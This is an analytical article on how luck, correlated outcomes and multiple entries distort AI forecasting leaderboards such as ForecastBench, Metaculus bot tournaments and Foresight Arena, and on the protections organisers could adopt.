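Suppose three such uncertainties each decide a third of the questions, with the same chances as in the earlier election example. An honest entry has an expected Brier score of 0.25. For an entry that bets on one outcome of each uncertainty, the expected score is 0.09 if all three guesses are right, 0.30 if two are, and 0.73 if none are. If a developer submits all eight combinations of guesses, their scores average 0.41, far worse than the honest entry's, but one of them will almost certainly lead the ranking.

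With more uncertainties, an entry can contain one wrong guess and still beat an honest entry. If there are seven, for example, an entry with six correct guesses has an expected score of 0.18. There are 128 possible combinations of outcomes, and each entry covers eight of them: its own and the seven that differ from it in one place. A developer can choose 16 entries that together cover all 128.

Leaderboards contain many entries. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 11, 2026, according to Dominus. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allowed only one prize-eligible bot per user, but Preseen had two bots in the top five. Developers probably submit several entries mainly to compare methods. But if the methods make different assumptions about major events, the one that happens to be right will still rank highest.

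### A hidden coin

Paleka and colleagues use a simple model to show how a benchmark can favour forecasters who gamble. A hidden fair coin decides whether all the other coins in a series have a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. One forecaster assumes two-thirds and states 67% for every flip, another assumes one-third and states 33%, and a calibrated forecaster states 50%. The table gives their expected log scores per flip, where higher is better.

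| Forecast for every flip | If the chance of heads is 2/3 | If the chance of heads is 1/3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The calibrated forecaster has the best average score, but in either case one of the gamblers has a better expected score. With 100 flips, the calibrated forecaster comes first only about 4% of the time. Paleka and colleagues conclude that when a benchmark compares many systems with different biases, the top-ranked system is probably overrated.

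An ordinary significance test wouldn't reveal the problem. If the chance of heads is two thirds, the forecaster who states 67% will typically lead the calibrated one by 1.7 standard errors after 100 flips and by 5.5 after 1,000. A researcher who treats the flips as independent would conclude that the leader is more skilled. The standard error accounts for luck in the individual flips but not in the hidden coin, which was tossed only once.

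If the flips were revealed one at a time, the calibrated forecaster could work out which case it was in, and its total score would never be more than 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) below the better gambler's. When it has to forecast 100 flips in advance, it finishes 5.7 behind on average.

Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models gamble like this, because their answers to related questions aren't very consistent. The gamble works only if a system makes the same assumption throughout. If it picks a side at random on each question, its lucky and unlucky guesses mostly cancel out, as they do when questions are unrelated.

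Researchers could test for the gamble by asking a system each question three times: once as written, once assuming party A wins and once assuming party B wins. An honest answer to the original question would be the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by each party's chance of winning, while a gambler's answer would be close to one of them. None of the 2026 results below includes such a test. The systems may handle conditional questions badly. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found this weakness about a year before the post, although newer systems may do better.

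Paleka and colleagues propose testing systems over several separate periods. The forecasts must also be made on different dates, so that an event such as the 2024 election is uncertain in only one period. A gambler with an even chance in each of three periods succeeds in all three only one time in eight. But a developer with eight entries can cover every combination, so this protection also requires a limit on entries.

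They also suggest borrowing risk-adjusted returns from finance, which compare an investor's average gain with how much the gains vary. This exposes a gambler only if researchers measure the variation between periods. Within a single period, the same lucky guess affects the gambler's score on every question, so the lead looks steady. Varying the questions may not prevent this because, as Paleka and colleagues note, an event such as the COVID-19 pandemic can affect nearly every question of practical interest.

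### Bots against professionals

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that 173 bots entered Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, 111 of them from outside Metaculus, and that 297 questions counted. The tournament had several protections against gaming. The bots forecast events that hadn't happened yet, and each question stayed open for only 90 minutes. Metaculus also weighted some questions to account for outcomes that might move together. The same ten bots led when the weights were removed.

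Metaculus ranked bots by the sum of their peer scores, so a bot couldn't win with a few lucky forecasts. Two bots had average scores high enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51 questions.

The ranking doesn't establish which bot was best. The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.2 to 22.6. The other bots in the top ten averaged between 13.2 and 18.3, and many of their intervals overlapped the winner's.

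Luck matters even more when an organiser compares many similar bots. Metaculus ran more than 60 bots with the same prompt but different language models or research tools. The best averaged 11.3 points against the others, with a standard error of about 2. If the bots had been equally good and their luck independent, the top one would still have averaged about 5 points. Luck alone therefore can't explain its score, but could easily explain its 2.4-point lead over the runner-up.

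To compare bots with people, Metaculus first chose the ten bots with the best scores on questions that its professional forecasters hadn't answered. It then compared these bots' combined forecasts with the professionals' combined forecasts on 99 other questions, so a bot got no credit in the comparison for luck on the first set. However, both sets covered the same months, so a lucky guess about one major event could have helped a bot on both.

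The comparison score is 100 times the logarithm of the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. The last column below converts the average score into a yes/no forecast. The summer result is from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent if professionals gave the outcome 70% |
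|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The bots improved greatly between 2025 and 2026, but neither 2026 result shows which team was better. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots' equivalent forecast could have been anywhere from 67% to 72%. In summer, the professionals' lead was so small that equally skilled teams would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. Luck could also easily explain the change between the two seasons.

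These results are for a team of selected bots. In summer, combining all 274 bots gave a score of −12.08, much worse than the top ten's. The professionals also did better in the individual rankings. Nine of the ten finished above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Wilson considers the individual comparison less reliable because luck is more likely to give someone the wrong rank when there are more competitors.

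The spring tournament also had a scoring flaw. Metaculus initially scored some questions about whole numbers, such as monthly aircraft deliveries, as if the answer could be any decimal. Some developers had their bots place all their probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers, which raised the bots' scores even if their forecasts were no better informed. Human forecasters couldn't easily do the same because they had to draw their forecasts on a screen. Metaculus converted such questions to a suitable format when it found them.

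### The Metaculus Cup

AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup decided on September 5, 2026. The human entrants shared the cash prize according to their points, so AI developers could gain mainly publicity. The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. The companies' extra work may add little, or he may just have been lucky.

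AI systems took three of the top five places, which is better evidence of the skill of AI forecasters as a group than first place is of the skill of Liang's bot. If a tenth of the entrants had been AI systems no better than the people, and each entrant's luck had been independent of the others', AI systems would have had less than a 1% chance of taking at least three of the top five places. But systems that use the same language models and news tend to succeed or fail together, so three high places are weaker evidence than three independent successes would be.

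The result also depends on who entered. The Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and that a four-month contest doesn't test forecasts over several years. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches rather than stringent head-to-head tests. Ranks can also be unstable. Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup but finished outside the top five in the next one.

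### What parity on ForecastBench means

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%.

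Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the forecasters are equal. With fewer questions, the confidence intervals are wider and more systems become "indistinguishable" from superforecasters. To establish parity, an organiser would need to choose a margin in advance, such as 0.01 in Brier score, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lay within it. The institute says that many intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

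The comparison also still uses the superforecasts from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human result. The institute makes the same point in its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

To limit the effect of early luck, ForecastBench makes new systems wait 50 days before they join the main ranking. A preliminary ranking includes them after about ten days, using only questions generated from statistical series. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in that ranking, and the top three came from one company, Torchcast. Good Judgment had warned in April that the questions resolved by then were mostly short-term or generated from statistical series.

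Dominus compared every entry with the prediction-market price that ForecastBench had shown it. An entry that just submitted this price would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index in August, and about three quarters of the entries on the main leaderboard scored no better. Of the 527 forecasters Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price after a correction for multiple testing, and none did significantly better.

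Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat the market price. Dominus calculates that if none of the 90 forecasters who weren't clearly worse than the market had a real advantage, about two would still appear to beat it by luck. He considers these two results meaningful anyway, because others had named both forecasters before he ran his tests. This argument works for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench included from the start as its human standard, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it ranked high on largely the same questions.

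A high rank may also depend on the question set. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on an AI system of that name, the system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions from active prediction markets. However, the average of its forecasts and the market's scored better than the market's alone. A sponsor who already uses market prices might therefore find the system useful even though it ranks below the market.

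### How many forecasts a ranking needs

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proposes a benchmark in which AI systems forecast events traded on Polymarket. A system's Alpha score is the market price's Brier score minus the system's own, so a system that copies the price scores zero.

Like Ann's lead over Ben, the Alpha score varies more the further the system's forecast is from the price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use this to estimate how many forecasts are needed to detect a true advantage over the market 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if no advantage exists. They assume even odds and forecasts that differ from the price by 15 points.

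| True advantage in Brier score | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

These figures depend heavily on the 15-point assumption. A system that differs from the price by 15 points and is always exactly right has an advantage of 0.0225, so an advantage of 0.02 requires near-perfect forecasts. A system that differs by only 10 points and is always exactly right has an advantage of 0.01. Detecting that advantage would take about 620 forecasts, instead of the 1,392 calculated under the 15-point assumption.

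Two other assumptions make the table understate how many forecasts a leaderboard needs. The first is that the organiser tests only one system, chosen in advance. If an organiser tests 100 systems and wants to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes about 960 forecasts instead of 348. The second is that the questions are independent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend standard errors that allow for groups of related questions, such as several about one election. If the seven questions in each of their rounds always came out the same way, 350 forecasts would provide only as much information as 50 independent ones.

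The paper's leaderboard comes from a simulation, and the well-known model names on it are only labels. Three of the simulated systems based their forecasts on the true probabilities plus some error and beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these leads was statistically significant after about 350 forecasts.

Paleka and colleagues would ideally also test final systems by having them trade for profit on live markets. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that profit depends on the timing and size of bets as well as accuracy. They cite a trial in which six leading language models lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi but an average of 1.1% on Polymarket.

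Profits also vary so much that, among enough traders, someone will make an enormous return by luck. The Preseen developer mentioned earlier multiplied $35 by about 55,000, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Someone who kept staking everything at fair odds would manage this about once in 55,000 attempts. That doesn't show that the developer was merely lucky.

Foresight Arena's best protection against gaming is its permanent public record. A system first submits an encrypted fingerprint of its forecasts and reveals the forecasts after the deadline, so rivals can't copy them in time and the developer can't alter them later. But if a system can leave forecasts unrevealed without penalty, its developer can withhold those that look bad after new information arrives. Counting every unrevealed forecast as 50% would only reduce this incentive, because 50% still scores better than a confident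 forecast that has gone wrong. Giving unrevealed forecasts the worst possible score would remove the incentive.

The benchmark doesn't prevent a developer from entering more than once. Each registered address can submit only one set of forecasts per round, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe as protection against fake identities. But anyone can register as many addresses as they like, so a developer could enter 16 systems with different assumptions and advertise the best. An organiser could require developers to prove their identity and name one main entry before the first question opens. Their other entries could appear on the leaderboard for research, but without a rank.
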